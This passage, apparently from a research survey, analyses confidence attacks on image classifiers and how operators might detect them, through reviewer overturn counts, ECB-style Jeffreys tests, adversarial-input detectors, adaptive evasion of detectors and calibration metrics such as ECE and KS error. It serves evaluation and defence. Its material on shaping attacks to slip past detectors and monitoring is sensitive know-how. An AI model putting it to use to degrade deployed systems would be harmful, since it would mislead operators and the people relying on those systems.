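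Operators can also run an auxiliary model on the same task and compare its predictions with the main model's, as Naveed and colleagues describe. A confidence attack doesn't change the overall rate of disagreement as long as both models keep their answers, but it can raise the rate among accepted answers. Suppose the second model disagrees with three quarters of the main model's wrong answers and one twentieth of its right ones, whatever their confidence. Among the 800 accepted answers, the two models then disagree on 96 before the exchange (12%) and 180 after it (22.5%). This comparison needs no labels, but it only works if the second model doesn't make all the same mistakes as the main one.

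### Records that the gate produces

The invariance argument covers accuracy over all answers. An operator with a gate may instead measure accuracy over accepted answers, since those are what the system acts on. Confidence affects this figure because it determines which answers are accepted. An operator who monitors "only accuracy" might therefore notice the attack if they mean accuracy over accepted answers.

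The deferred answers are useful as well. Human reviewers look at them anyway, and in doing so they produce labels. If the reviewers always find the right answer, the records look like this:

| State | Accuracy of accepted answers | Deferred answers that reviewers overturn |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Lowering | none accepted | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| Exchange | 75% | 0 of 200 (0%) |
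| Flattening | 80% | none deferred |

The exchange is obvious from the reviewers' corrections, although no record of the confidence distribution can reveal it. The reviewers used to correct more than half of the cases they received but now correct none. On the clean system, the chance of ten deferred cases in a row without a correction would be about 1 in 10,000. This check needs no extra labelling, but somebody has to count the corrections and recognise that a fall can be bad news, because a manager could easily take it as a sign that the model had improved.

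Real reviewers make mistakes and may go along with the model's answer, which would shrink the contrast. An attacker who knew about the count could also leave some wrong answers in the deferred group, but fewer errors would then get through the gate.

### What operators are known to monitor

The best-documented practice comes from banking. The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises large banks in the euro area, many of which use their own models to estimate each customer's probability of default. In its *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019), the ECB asks for yearly results on both the calibration of these estimates and their ranking of customers. Its *Instructions for supervised entities on how to complete the form* (2024) still require significant banks to report validation results for all approved internal models.

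The calibration check is a Jeffreys test, which banks run on each rating grade and on the whole portfolio. For a group of $N$ customers with estimated default probability $\text{PD}$, of whom $D$ defaulted during the year, the test computes

$$p = F_{\text{Beta}\left(D+\frac12,\;N-D+\frac12\right)}(\text{PD}),$$

where $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution. Roughly, $p$ is the probability, given the observed defaults, that the true default rate is no higher than the bank's estimate. A value near zero means that the bank has underestimated the risk. For ranking, banks compare the current AUROC with its value when they first validated the model.

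These checks carry over to the 1,000 answers if a wrong answer stands for a default and one minus confidence stands for $\text{PD}$:

- After the exchange, the group at 0.9 has an estimated error of 10% and an actual error of 25%, so $p$ is practically zero and the test fails. For all 1,000 answers together, the estimate and the actual error are both 20%, and the test passes. Only the test by group reveals the attack.
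- Flattening passes the calibration test, but the fall in AUROC from 0.75 to 0.5 exposes it.
- Lowering passes both checks. The Jeffreys test is one-sided, and the model is now wrong less often than its confidence implies, which counts as caution. The AUROC stays at 0.75.

These two checks would catch the attacks that are hard to see in mean confidence but miss the one that is easy to see there. Testing in only one direction makes sense for a supervisor who wants banks to hold enough capital, but it would suit an attacker who wants a lender to overprice its loans. The ECB's instructions also cover stability and define a matrix of how many customers move between rating grades, which would show a mass move towards riskier grades. However, the reports are annual, so an attack could run for months before anyone examined the results.

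Operators of other AI systems may not keep records like these. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) describe monitoring practice as nascent and report a lack of trusted guidelines for methods and tools. Their report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology draws on three workshops and 87 papers. One workshop attendee called the recording of uncertainty "underappreciated, in fact, ignored". The remark seems to refer to uncertainty in monitoring results, not a model's confidence in its answers, so it is weak evidence about whether operators keep such records.

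Researchers have proposed ways to monitor calibration in medicine, but these proposals don't show that hospitals use them. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes a system that updates calibration curves as patients' outcomes arrive and raises a flag when the error passes a threshold. It also describes a method that works without labels, using a regression model to estimate calibration from a summary of new patients' data, such as their average risk score. This method could respond to lowering, but it would miss the exchange if average scores were its only input.

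The review also notes that changes in clinical conditions can make calibration drift while overall accuracy stays stable. A confidence attack produces the same pattern, so an operator who notices it can't yet conclude that an attack occurred. Evaluators should report how often operators notice a problem separately from how often they identify an attack.

Whether a monitor detects an attack also depends on how the operator sets it up. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) tests a type of control chart called CUSUM, which accumulates evidence of miscalibration over time, on an image classifier. With the classifier's raw confidence scores, the accumulated total grew without limit from the start because the scores were already miscalibrated. In another run, images of unfamiliar subtypes were introduced at the 3,501st step and worsened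 the calibration. Charts set to look for some forms of miscalibration detected the change, but charts set for the opposite forms did not. An operator who monitors only for overconfidence could likewise miss an underconfidence attack.

*When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) warns that someone who tests calibration every day and raises an alarm whenever $p<0.05$ will almost certainly get false alarms within a year, even if nothing changes. The expected number is 365 × 0.05, or about 18. The paper proposes a monitor that controls the false alarm rate however long it runs. An evaluator who reports that a monitor detected an attack should therefore also report how often it raises an alarm when there is no attack.

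### When the attacker wants to be noticed

So far, an alarm has counted as a failure for the attacker, but the attacker mentioned earlier who wants the model withdrawn needs one. Emde and colleagues assume that operators regularly monitor both accuracy and calibration, so an abnormal value in either could lead to a costly investigation. Defences against misclassification may stop this attacker from damaging accuracy, but they protect calibration less, so the attacker damages calibration instead and relies on the operator's monitoring to raise the alarm.

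The logic is sound, but the argument depends heavily on its premise, for which Emde and colleagues cite no source. The ECB's instructions support something like it for credit risk, though on a yearly schedule. The evidence from Naveed and colleagues and from Rao and colleagues gives little reason to think that calibration monitoring is routine elsewhere. Emde and colleagues also show that attacks can change calibration error, but not that an operator would withdraw a model in response. An operator might recalibrate it or block the source of the suspicious inputs.

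If the operator withdraws the model, reviewers can face the same workload as after a successful underconfidence attack. In the 1,000-answer example, they handled 200 cases before the attack. They would handle all 1,000 if the attack lowered the model's confidence, or if the operator withdrew the model after an exchange. An attacker who wants to use up the reviewers' time can therefore succeed whether or not anyone notices, but one who wants errors to pass the gate needs the model to stay in service.

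An evaluator therefore has to state what the attacker wants and how the operator would respond to an alarm before counting that alarm for or against the attack. The operator's response depends partly on the false alarm rate. An operator who has already investigated 18 false alarms this year is less likely to withdraw the model after another alarm, which hinders an attacker who wants the model out of service but helps one who wants to stay hidden.

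## Testing detectors of adversarial inputs

An adversarial-input detector is an extra test that the operator has to add, unlike the records in the previous section, which are by-products of running a system. Some arguments that detectors miss confidence attacks are about accuracy. Dang and colleagues write that confidence attacks "evade detection" because accuracy stays high, and they call Galil and El-Yaniv's attack undetectable by standard robustness checks because it leaves the predictions unchanged. These arguments don't apply to a detector that examines the image or the model's internal activations, because it doesn't need a wrong answer to detect an attack. Obadinma and colleagues ran three such detectors, with mixed results.

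### How the three detectors work

Each detector converts an image into a set of numbers and passes them to a logistic regression, a simple classifier that estimates the probability that the image was manipulated.

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) describes how an input's neighbours are arranged around it inside the model. At each layer, the detector finds the $k$ nearest neighbours in a batch of other inputs and compares their distances $r_1\le\dots\le r_k$:

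$$\text{LID}(x)=-\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

Distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an estimate of 1.7, while distances of 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give 12.5. The detector relies on manipulated inputs having noticeably different values from both clean images and images with random noise.

The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an input's internal features are from those of the nearest class. It uses the training images to calculate the average features $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the features ordinarily vary. For an input with features $f(x)$, the distance is

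$$d(x)=\min_c\sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)}.$$

A deviation therefore counts for less in a direction in which ordinary images vary a lot.

SpectralDefense uses a Fourier transform to break an image down into waves of different frequencies and records how strong each wave is. Obadinma and colleagues used a version that works on the image, not on the model's internal features.

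It is unclear which attacks the researchers used to train the detectors. They describe LID's training set as clean, noisy and adversarial images, but don't specify whether the adversarial images came from misclassification attacks or from the attack under test. If the detectors were trained only on misclassification attacks, a low score might just mean that they need retraining. If they were also trained on the confidence attacks, a low score would mean that these attacks leave fewer of the traces the detectors measure. The researchers also tried several settings for LID and the Mahalanobis detector and reported the best result, which probably makes both look somewhat better than they would in use.

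### What the detectors caught

The experiment used a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. Obadinma and colleagues adapted two existing misclassification attacks to change confidence instead. The black-box Square Attack tries random square-shaped changes to the image, while white-box projected gradient descent uses the model's gradients to choose its changes.

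The table gives the detection AUC, which is the AUROC (in percent) for telling manipulated images from ordinary ones, so guessing scores 50.

| Dataset | Detector | Black-box: misclassification | Black-box: under-confidence | Black-box: over-confidence | White-box: misclassification | White-box: under-confidence | White-box: over-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LID | 90.1 | 54.2 | 63.9 | 93.7 | 64.5 | 88.7 |
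| CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | 99.8 | 90.2 | 78.1 | 99.3 | 83.1 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | SpectralDefense | 100 | 70.5 | 52.3 | 100 | 74.9 | 94.2 |
| Caltech-101 | LID | 70.2 | 62.5 | 65.3 | 84.8 | 53.6 | 89.1 |
| Caltech-101 | Mahalanobis | 88.9 | 81.9 | 73.9 | 91.6 | 60.1 | 90.6 |
| Caltech-101 | SpectralDefense | 98.0 | 59.1 | 51.8 | 93.4 | 67.8 | 93.7 |
| Traffic signs | LID | 86.3 | 71.4 | 72.5 | 95.7 | 88.8 | 94.6 |
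| Traffic signs | Mahalanobis | 95.5 | 83.7 | 74.4 | 100 | 94.6 | 97.9 |
| Traffic signs | SpectralDefense | 99.1 | 83.0 | 50.4 | 99.4 | 94.8 | 99.0 |

The black-box results support the stealth claim. Obadinma and colleagues also tested the maximum miscalibration attack, bringing the number of black-box comparisons to 27. Detection was worse for the confidence attack in all of them, and by more than 20 points in 12. The attacks could still be detected, however. The Mahalanobis detector was the best of the three against every black-box confidence attack, scoring between 73.9 and 90.2.

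The white-box results support the claim much less. On CIFAR-100, all three detectors still caught the overconfidence attack fairly reliably, and on Caltech-101 two of them scored slightly higher against it than against the misclassification attack. On traffic signs, seven of the nine scores against confidence attacks were above 90, and the lowest was 87.0. The attacker's clearest white-box success was the underconfidence attack on Caltech-101, where the detectors scored between 53.6 and 67.8.

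Small differences in these scores don't mean much. When a model gets most answers right, maximum miscalibration is mostly an underconfidence attack, so the two should be about equally easy to detect. Their scores are within 4 points of each other in 16 of 18 comparisons, but differ by 10.1 points in one. On Caltech-101, detectors did better against overconfidence in two cases, but only by 4.3 and 0.3 points, so it's safer to treat these as ties.

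### Why detection falls

The detectors can't depend on an attack pushing the input across the boundary between two answers, because they caught the white-box overconfidence attack, which doesn't cross it. The usual explanation, that confidence attacks never cross this boundary, is therefore not enough. Crossing might still make an attack easier to detect, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

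Another possibility is that the model's internal features stay close to those of the original class. Obadinma and colleagues plotted the features of 200 images of bicycles and trains before and after each attack. The overconfidence attack moved the two classes further apart, while the underconfidence attack moved most images close to the boundary. If closeness to the class were the explanation, overconfidence attacks should be harder for the Mahalanobis detector to catch than underconfidence attacks. They were harder to catch on all three datasets in the black-box results, but easier on all three in the white-box results. The explanation also doesn't work for SpectralDefense, which doesn't use internal features but still lost up to 49 points.

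The reversal makes more sense if detection depends on how much the attack alters the image. The black-box overconfidence attack stops once confidence is close to 1, and many images start there. The median number of queries to the model was one on all three datasets, so the attack probably changed many images very little or not at all. No detector can find an attack on an unchanged image. If a share $u$ of the "attacked" images is identical to the originals, and the detector has an AUC of $A$ on the rest, the overall score is

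$$\text{AUC}=50u+A(1-u).$$

With half the images unchanged, even a perfect detector would score only 75. (The Mahalanobis detector's 78.1 on CIFAR-100 suggests that the share there was below 44%.)

The white-box attacks differ in the opposite direction. To avoid changing the label, Obadinma and colleagues applied only a small part of each proposed change in the underconfidence attack, but most of it in the overconfidence attack. So the overconfidence attack probably altered images very little in its black-box version and a lot in its white-box version. The SpectralDefense scores fit this pattern, at 50 to 52 for the black-box version and 94 to 99 for the white-box version.

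The attacks also begin differently. The original Square Attack starts by covering the image with vertical stripes, but Obadinma and colleagues removed this step from the confidence versions because it tended to flip labels. Regular patterns like stripes are easy to find with a Fourier transform, which may be why SpectralDefense detected the black-box misclassification attack almost perfectly but did much worse against the confidence attacks. If so, a misclassification attack without the stripes would also be harder to detect.

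I think the amount and pattern of the changes explain these results better than the unchanged label does. But Obadinma and colleagues report only the maximum change they allowed, which was the same for all the confidence attacks, and not the size of the changes the attacks made. Size may not explain everything, either, because with the same attack settings, the Mahalanobis detector scored 60.1 against white-box underconfidence attacks on Caltech-101 and 94.6 on traffic signs.

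An attack can be easy to detect even if it has little effect. On CIFAR-100, the white-box overconfidence attack raised average confidence only from 0.916 to 0.951, yet it was the easiest white-box confidence attack to detect. On Caltech-101, the same attack improved the model's calibration, and the detectors still scored around 90.

### Misclassification attacks can avoid detectors too

The main objection to the comparison is that its misclassification attacks were not designed to avoid the detectors. An adaptive attacker, who designs the attack with the detector in mind, may do much better. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers and evaded each one with misclassification attacks designed against it.

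One of these detectors adds an extra class for manipulated images to the model. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks by someone who didn't know about it. An attacker who knew the detector's parameters succeeded every time and had to increase the average change to the image by only about 10%. An attacker who knew how the defender had trained the model, but not its parameters, could train a similar model on separate data and create images to fool it, which then fooled the real model 98% of the time.

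Even without an adaptive attacker, detection depends heavily on which misclassification attack the evaluator picks. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt a detector that caught 99% of simple attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Against a stronger attack that ignored the detector, the best version they could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images. Another detector measures how typical an image's features are of the class the model assigns to it. In 80% of cases on CIFAR-10, the misclassified image looked more typical of its new, wrong class than the original did of the class it was assigned.

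These results are from 2017, and the three detectors in Obadinma and colleagues' experiment are newer (two from 2018 and one from 2021), so the results don't prove that an attacker could evade them. But later work gives little reason to expect that these detectors would resist evasion. Obadinma and colleagues write that defences generally struggle to keep pace with attacks, and they cite a 2018 study by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner that circumvented defences based on hiding the model's gradients.

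The experiment shows an advantage for confidence attacks only when the attacker ignores the detector. That advantage could still matter to an attacker who doesn't know about the detector or lacks the skill to evade it.

### Comparing confidence before and after a transformation

Another type of detector, feature squeezing, simplifies the image, for example by smoothing it or reducing the number of colours, and runs the model on both versions. If the class probabilities differ too much, the detector flags the image. This could work well against confidence attacks because it measures a shift in probabilities even when the predicted class stays the same.

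In the four-option question from the first section, the attack lowers B from 0.9 to 0.5. If the transformation undoes the attack completely, B rises by 0.4 and the other options fall by 0.4 in total, for a combined difference of 0.8. An attack that raises a wrong answer from 0.6 to 0.9 gives a difference of 0.6. Raising an answer from 0.9 to 0.99 gives only 0.18, which the detector could easily miss. Attacks that change confidence more are easier for this detector to catch, as long as the transformation undoes the attack and leaves the model's confidence on ordinary images unchanged.

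None of the three detectors that Obadinma and colleagues tested works this way. In another experiment, they used 100 CIFAR-100 images and calculated a lower bound on the model's average confidence when random noise is added to each image. The bound was only slightly lower for images under an underconfidence attack than for the originals, although the margins of error were very large. This hints that noise removes much of the attack's effect, so comparing confidence with and without noise could reveal the attack. However, the noise-averaged model was right on only 74% of the original images, compared with 88% for the ordinary model, so a detector that used this much noise might raise many false alarms.

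### Controls for a fair test

An evaluator should train each detector twice, once on misclassification attacks alone and once with the confidence attack included, and report both scores. The difference shows how much the attack's ability to evade detection depends on its being absent from the training data. The test images should not be used to train the detector or choose its settings.

The two kinds of attack should also start from the same images and make changes of the same average size. A shared upper limit on size isn't enough, because one attack may reach it while the other stays far below. If the attack leaves some images unchanged, the evaluator should report their share and measure detection separately on the altered ones. Obadinma and colleagues also attacked images that the model already got wrong, which standard misclassification attacks leave out. A fair comparison should therefore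 use only images that both attacks can target.

AUC is a poor guide to how a detector would perform in use, because it averages over false-alarm rates that no operator would accept. Suppose the detector's scores for ordinary and manipulated images follow normal distributions with the same spread. The share of attacks it catches at a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$ is then

$$\text{detection rate}=\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})+\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\right),$$

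where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and AUC is a fraction between 0 and 1. Applied to the Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-100, with false alarms on 1% of ordinary images, this gives:

| Attack | Detection AUC | Estimated share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box misclassification | 99.8 | 96% |
| Black-box underconfidence | 90.2 | 31% |
| White-box misclassification | 99.3 | 87% |
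| White-box overconfidence | 96.7 | 61% |

These estimates are rough because real scores may not follow normal distributions. Still, a fall of 2.6 points in AUC could mean that the detector misses 39% of attacks instead of 13%, so the white-box exceptions may be less reassuring than they look. An evaluator should measure the detection rate directly at a fixed false-alarm rate.

Finally, both attackers should get the chance to adapt to the detector. In the notation used earlier for specifying the attack, this adds one condition,

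$$D(\tilde{x})\le\tau,$$

where $D$ is the detector's score and $\tau$ is the threshold for an alarm. The evaluator can then compare how much damage each attacker can still do. This takes some care, because a poorly designed adaptive attack makes the detector look better than it is. Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to evade one detector failed, with 60% of the attacks still detected, and they had to reformulate the attack's objective.

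In such a test, a confidence attacker can start from the unmodified image, which keeps its label and usually avoids an alarm, and accept whatever shift in confidence the detector allows. This is one clear advantage over a misclassification attacker, who fails without crossing the decision boundary. It's unclear how much the advantage matters, because Carlini and Wagner's attackers could cross the boundary every time against the extra-class detector with only slightly larger changes.

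## Measuring the shift in confidence and calibration

Some measures of a confidence attack's success track how far confidence moved, and others track whether it moved away from accuracy. An attack can score high on the first kind and low on the second, because a large shift in confidence sometimes improves calibration.

### How far confidence moved

The simplest measure compares each item's confidence before and after the attack, and it doesn't need labels. If $p_i$ is the confidence of answer $i$ before the attack and $p'_i$ its confidence afterwards, the shift is $s_i=p'_i-p_i$ (zero for any item whose answer changed). An evaluator can average the shift with or without its sign:

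$$\bar{s}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i,\qquad \bar{a}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|s_i| .$$

In the ten-answer example from the first section, the signed average is −0.13 and the absolute average is 0.25. The signed average is closer to zero because the attack raised confidence on two wrong answers, which cancels part of the fall on the right ones. An evaluator who has labels can avoid this cancellation by averaging right and wrong answers separately, which gives −0.27 and +0.20 respectively.

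Increases and decreases in confidence can't cancel out in an average of absolute changes, but that average also counts changes the attack didn't cause. If a model's confidence varies from run to run, the average will be above zero even for two runs on the same unaltered inputs. The evaluator should measure this baseline first and compare the average change under attack with it.

A third option is the share of items whose confidence moved by at least a target amount. The result depends heavily on the target, so it's better to plot the share for every target from 0 to 1. The area under that curve is the average absolute change in confidence. The curve also shows whether the attack moved a few items a lot or many items slightly.

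Changing a model's confidence by a given amount can take many more queries in one direction than in the other. Obadinma and colleagues took CIFAR-100 images on which a ResNet-50 had a confidence of about 0.9 and tried to move it by 0.1. Lowering it took 8.5 queries on average, and raising it took 36.5. They conclude that underconfidence attacks are more efficient, but much of the difference may come from measuring confidence on a probability scale. Softmax works with differences between class scores, which correspond to the log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 changes the log odds by about three times as much as going from 0.9 to 0.8. For images that started at 0.8, where the changes in log odds are closer in size, lowering confidence took 6.5 queries on average and raising it took 9.8. The scale can't explain the whole difference, though, because on a Vision Transformer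 (an image classifier with a different architecture) the averages from 0.8 were 8.8 and 55.8.

### How far ECE can rise

None of these shifts tells the evaluator whether confidence became less accurate. ECE is the usual measure of that. These are the black-box results on CIFAR-100 for a ResNet-50 with an accuracy of 0.881:

| Attack | ECE | KS error | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.035 | 0.916 |
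| Underconfidence | 0.540 | 0.479 | 0.465 |
| Overconfidence | 0.124 | 0.124 | 0.996 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.606 | 0.497 | 0.502 |
| Random confidence | 0.558 | 0.461 | 0.514 |

KS error, explained below, measures calibration without bins. The maximum miscalibration attack damaged calibration the most, although it lowered mean confidence less than the underconfidence attack. This is the same cancellation as in the ten-answer example.

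The attack's ECE of 0.606 is 61% of the ceiling given earlier, $1-q/K$ for accuracy $q$ and $K$ classes. Here the ceiling is 1 − 0.881/100 ≈ 0.991.

Obadinma and colleagues attribute the shortfall to running too few steps. But when they varied the number of steps from 100 to 5,000, ECE levelled off after about 500 steps, so the attack's objective is a more likely reason. Closing the gap between the top answer and the runner-up can leave both with a confidence of about 0.5. If every right answer had a confidence of 0.5 and every wrong one had a confidence of 1, ECE would be 0.881 × 0.5 + 0.119 × 1 ≈ 0.56, close to the measured 0.606. The attack therefore does about as well as its objective allows, and an attacker with a better objective might do considerably more damage.

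Maximum miscalibration was also effective in the other black-box experiments. It raised the ResNet-50's ECE from 0.035 to 0.397 on Caltech-101 and from 0.019 to 0.419 on traffic signs. The Vision Transformer's ECE reached 0.616 on CIFAR-100. Model size made no clear difference, as the ECE after the attack was 0.531 for a smaller ResNet and 0.539 for a larger one.

Obadinma and colleagues write that the attacks often increase ECE more than tenfold, but this ratio depends mostly on the ECE before the attack. The ResNet-50 on traffic signs and the Vision Transformer on Caltech-101 both ended with an ECE of about 0.42. That was a 22-fold increase for the ResNet-50 but only a threefold increase for the Vision Transformer, which started much higher, at 0.137. An evaluator should report ECE before and after the attack instead of the ratio.

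### Attacks that lower ECE

Emde and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They tested a standard model and one with adversarial training, meaning it was trained on data that included manipulated images. They measured ECE with bins that hold equal numbers of answers, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those of Obadinma and colleagues, who used 15 bins of equal width. The table gives ECE in percent for the smaller of two limits on the change to the image.

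| Attack | Right answers | Wrong answers | Standard model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.70 | 9.03 |
| Lower the true class | confidence falls | tends to rise | 47.23 | 11.62 |
| Lower the predicted class | falls | falls | 25.17 | 13.54 |
| Raise the predicted class | rises | rises | 23.72 | 0.91 |
| Raise the true class | rises | tends to fall | 1.06 | 7.36 |

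The largest increase in calibration error was from 3.70% to 47.23% for the standard model and from 9.03% to 13.54% for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training therefore limited the increase but made calibration worse when there was no attack.

However, raising confidence in the predicted class reduced the adversarially trained model's ECE from 9.03% to 0.91%. As with the graph attacks that lowered ECE, the model must have been underconfident at the start. When the same attack was allowed the larger change, ECE was 3.42%, presumably because confidence rose above accuracy.

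Suppose a model's accuracy exceeds its mean confidence by $d$ in every bin, and an attack raises every confidence value by $s$. ECE then goes from $d$ to $|d-s|$, so it falls when $s<2d$ and rises only when the attack raises confidence by more than twice the original gap.

The overconfidence attacks by Obadinma and colleagues fit this account:

| Model and dataset | Accuracy | Mean confidence before | ECE before | ECE after, black-box | ECE after, white-box |
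|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.881 | 0.916 | 0.052 | 0.124 | 0.072 |
| ResNet-50, traffic signs | 0.972 | 0.980 | 0.019 | 0.029 | 0.020 |
| ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | 0.966 | 0.936 | 0.035 | 0.028 | 0.018 |
| Vision Transformer, CIFAR-100 | 0.935 | 0.882 | 0.064 | 0.043 | 0.045 |
| Vision Transformer, traffic signs | 0.947 | 0.922 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.037 |
| Vision Transformer, Caltech-101 | 0.961 | 0.825 | 0.137 | 0.081 | 0.086 |

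ECE rose for the two models that started out overconfident and fell for the four that started out underconfident, under both the black-box and white-box attacks. On Caltech-101, the black-box attack raised the ResNet-50's mean confidence from 0.936 to 0.992. The model had been underconfident by 0.030 and was now overconfident by 0.026, so its ECE fell from 0.035 to 0.028.

A single extra error among the 500 test images would remove that particular fall, because it would lower the measured accuracy from 0.966 to the break-even value of 0.964, halfway between the two mean confidences. The fall from 0.064 to 0.043 for the Vision Transformer on CIFAR-100 and the fall to 0.91% on ImageNet are more reliable evidence.

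ECE can also rise when confidence becomes more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. An attack that raises the true class's probability increases confidence on right answers and tends to lower it on wrong ones. With the smaller limit, this attack reduced the standard ImageNet model's ECE from 3.70% to 1.06%, but with the larger limit it raised ECE to 10.62%.

A change in ECE alone therefore doesn't measure an attack's success. An evaluator should first check whether the unattacked model is over- or underconfident, and then report the change in ECE next to the shift in confidence. The starting error also matters when comparing defences. Temperature scaling reduced the ResNet-50's clean ECE on CIFAR-100 to 0.034, but the maximum miscalibration attack then raised it to 0.643, slightly above the 0.606 it reached under attack without any defence.

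Compression scaling, one of the defences that Obadinma and colleagues propose, left an ECE of only 0.218 after the same attack, but a low ECE doesn't mean that a defence has undone the attack. Compression scaling remaps low confidence values to higher ones, which brings mean confidence back towards the model's high accuracy. But it aims to keep the answers in the same order of confidence, so a wrong answer that the attack moved above the right ones stays there.

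### Cancellation inside bins

On the adversarially trained ImageNet model, lowering the true class's score gave an ECE of 11.62%, while lowering the predicted class's score gave 13.54%. This is odd because the first attack, unlike the second, uses the labels and should harm calibration more. The two attacks are identical when the model is right, since the true and predicted classes are the same. When the model is wrong, the first attack tends to raise its confidence, while the second lowers it.

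ECE can rank them the other way round. For example, a model gives ten answers a confidence of 0.6, and eight are right. One attack lowers every confidence to 0.55. The other lowers confidence in the right answers to 0.55 and raises it in the two wrong ones to 0.65.

| State | ECE, four bins | ECE, ten bins | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| Lower everything | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.223 |
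| Lower right answers, raise wrong ones | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.247 |

With four bins, each 0.25 wide, all ten answers share a bin in every state. Raising confidence in the two wrong answers brings the bin's average confidence closer to its accuracy, so the more harmful attack gets the lower ECE. With ten bins, 0.55 and 0.65 fall into different bins and ECE more than doubles, although the answers and their confidence values are the same.

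This could explain the ImageNet results. Attacks on the adversarially trained model had less effect, so many right and wrong answers probably stayed in the same bins. On the standard model, the attack probably separated them enough to avoid most of the cancellation, and the attack with labels produced by far the higher ECE.

Some scores cancel much more. Cheng, Modi and colleagues measure an attack with a signed miscalibration score in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025). They use the formula for ECE without the absolute value:

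$$\text{MCS}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr).$$

This score always equals overall accuracy minus mean confidence, regardless of the bins. Its sign shows the direction of the error, with positive values meaning underconfidence. But overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out. In the ten-answer example from the first section, the score after the attack is 0.7 − 0.62 = 0.08, while the ECE is 0.62.

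### Small samples

Using more bins reduces cancellation, but it leaves fewer answers in each bin, so chance alone gives even a perfectly calibrated model a positive ECE. If $M$ bins hold equal numbers of answers, its expected value is roughly

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{chance}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2Mv}{\pi n}},$$

where $v$ is the average of $p(1-p)$ over the answers. For confidence values around 0.8 and 15 bins, this is 0.087 with 200 answers, 0.055 with 500 and 0.012 with 10,000.

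*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) measured this bias by simulating answers from a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence values resembled those of a real image classifier. With 200 answers and 15 bins of equal width, ECE systematically indicated a large calibration error. Bins that are too wide can also bias ECE downwards by hiding real errors. The best number of bins grows with the sample size. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derives upper limits on the bias, and the number of bins that minimises it.

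The bias is worst for well-calibrated models, so it inflates the measurement before an attack more than the one after it. Suppose the true calibration error rises from 0 to 0.30. With 500 answers, the evaluator might measure 0.055 before the attack and about 0.30 after it, because random differences mostly cancel when every bin is wrong in the same direction. The measured increase is then about 0.25 instead of 0.30, and the effect of a weak attack might not show up at all.

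An evaluator can estimate the chance level for their own data by keeping the model's confidence values, randomly marking each answer right with probability equal to its confidence, and calculating ECE. Repeating this many times gives the range of ECE to expect from a calibrated model. They need separate ranges for before and after the attack, because the attack changes $v$ and how the answers are spread over the bins.

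Roelofs and colleagues found that estimates of calibration error are less biased when bins hold equal numbers of answers than when they have equal width. They also propose a method that chooses the number of bins automatically. It adds bins as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next, assuming that a reasonable model is right more often when it is more confident. For seven of ten models, this method picked the same recalibration technique as their best estimate of the true error, while ordinary ECE did so for three.

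Maximum miscalibration breaks that assumption, because it gives wrong answers the highest confidence. In the ten-answer example, all the answers in the less confident half are right after the attack, and most of those in the more confident half are wrong. So the method, which works well on ordinary models, stops at a single bin and gives an error of 0.08 instead of 0.62.

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, measure calibration error without bins. They use part of the data to train a function that corrects the model's confidence, then measure how much the correction helps on the rest. If even a good correction brings no improvement, the model was well calibrated. An imperfect correction function finds only part of the error, so the estimate is on average no higher than the true value. This makes it a cautious measure of calibration error after an attack. The change from before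 the attack is harder to interpret, because the difference between two underestimates could be too high or too low.

Their method also splits the error exactly into overconfidence and underconfidence. The split shows when a confidence attack has shifted a model from one to the other without changing the total error. On Caltech-101, for example, the overconfidence attack barely changed the ResNet-50's ECE but turned the model from underconfident to overconfident.

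### Kolmogorov–Smirnov calibration error

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) calibration error doesn't need bins either. The evaluator sorts the answers from lowest to highest confidence, adds up the differences between correctness and confidence along the way, and takes the largest total in either direction:

$$\text{KS}=\max_{1\le k\le n}\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(c_i-p_i)\right| .$$

If the model is underconfident at every confidence level, the running total keeps growing, so the KS error equals accuracy minus mean confidence, as does ECE. The KS error is less affected by chance than ECE with many bins is. For 500 answers with confidence around 0.8 from a perfectly calibrated model, the expected KS error is about 0.022, compared with 0.055 for ECE with 15 bins.

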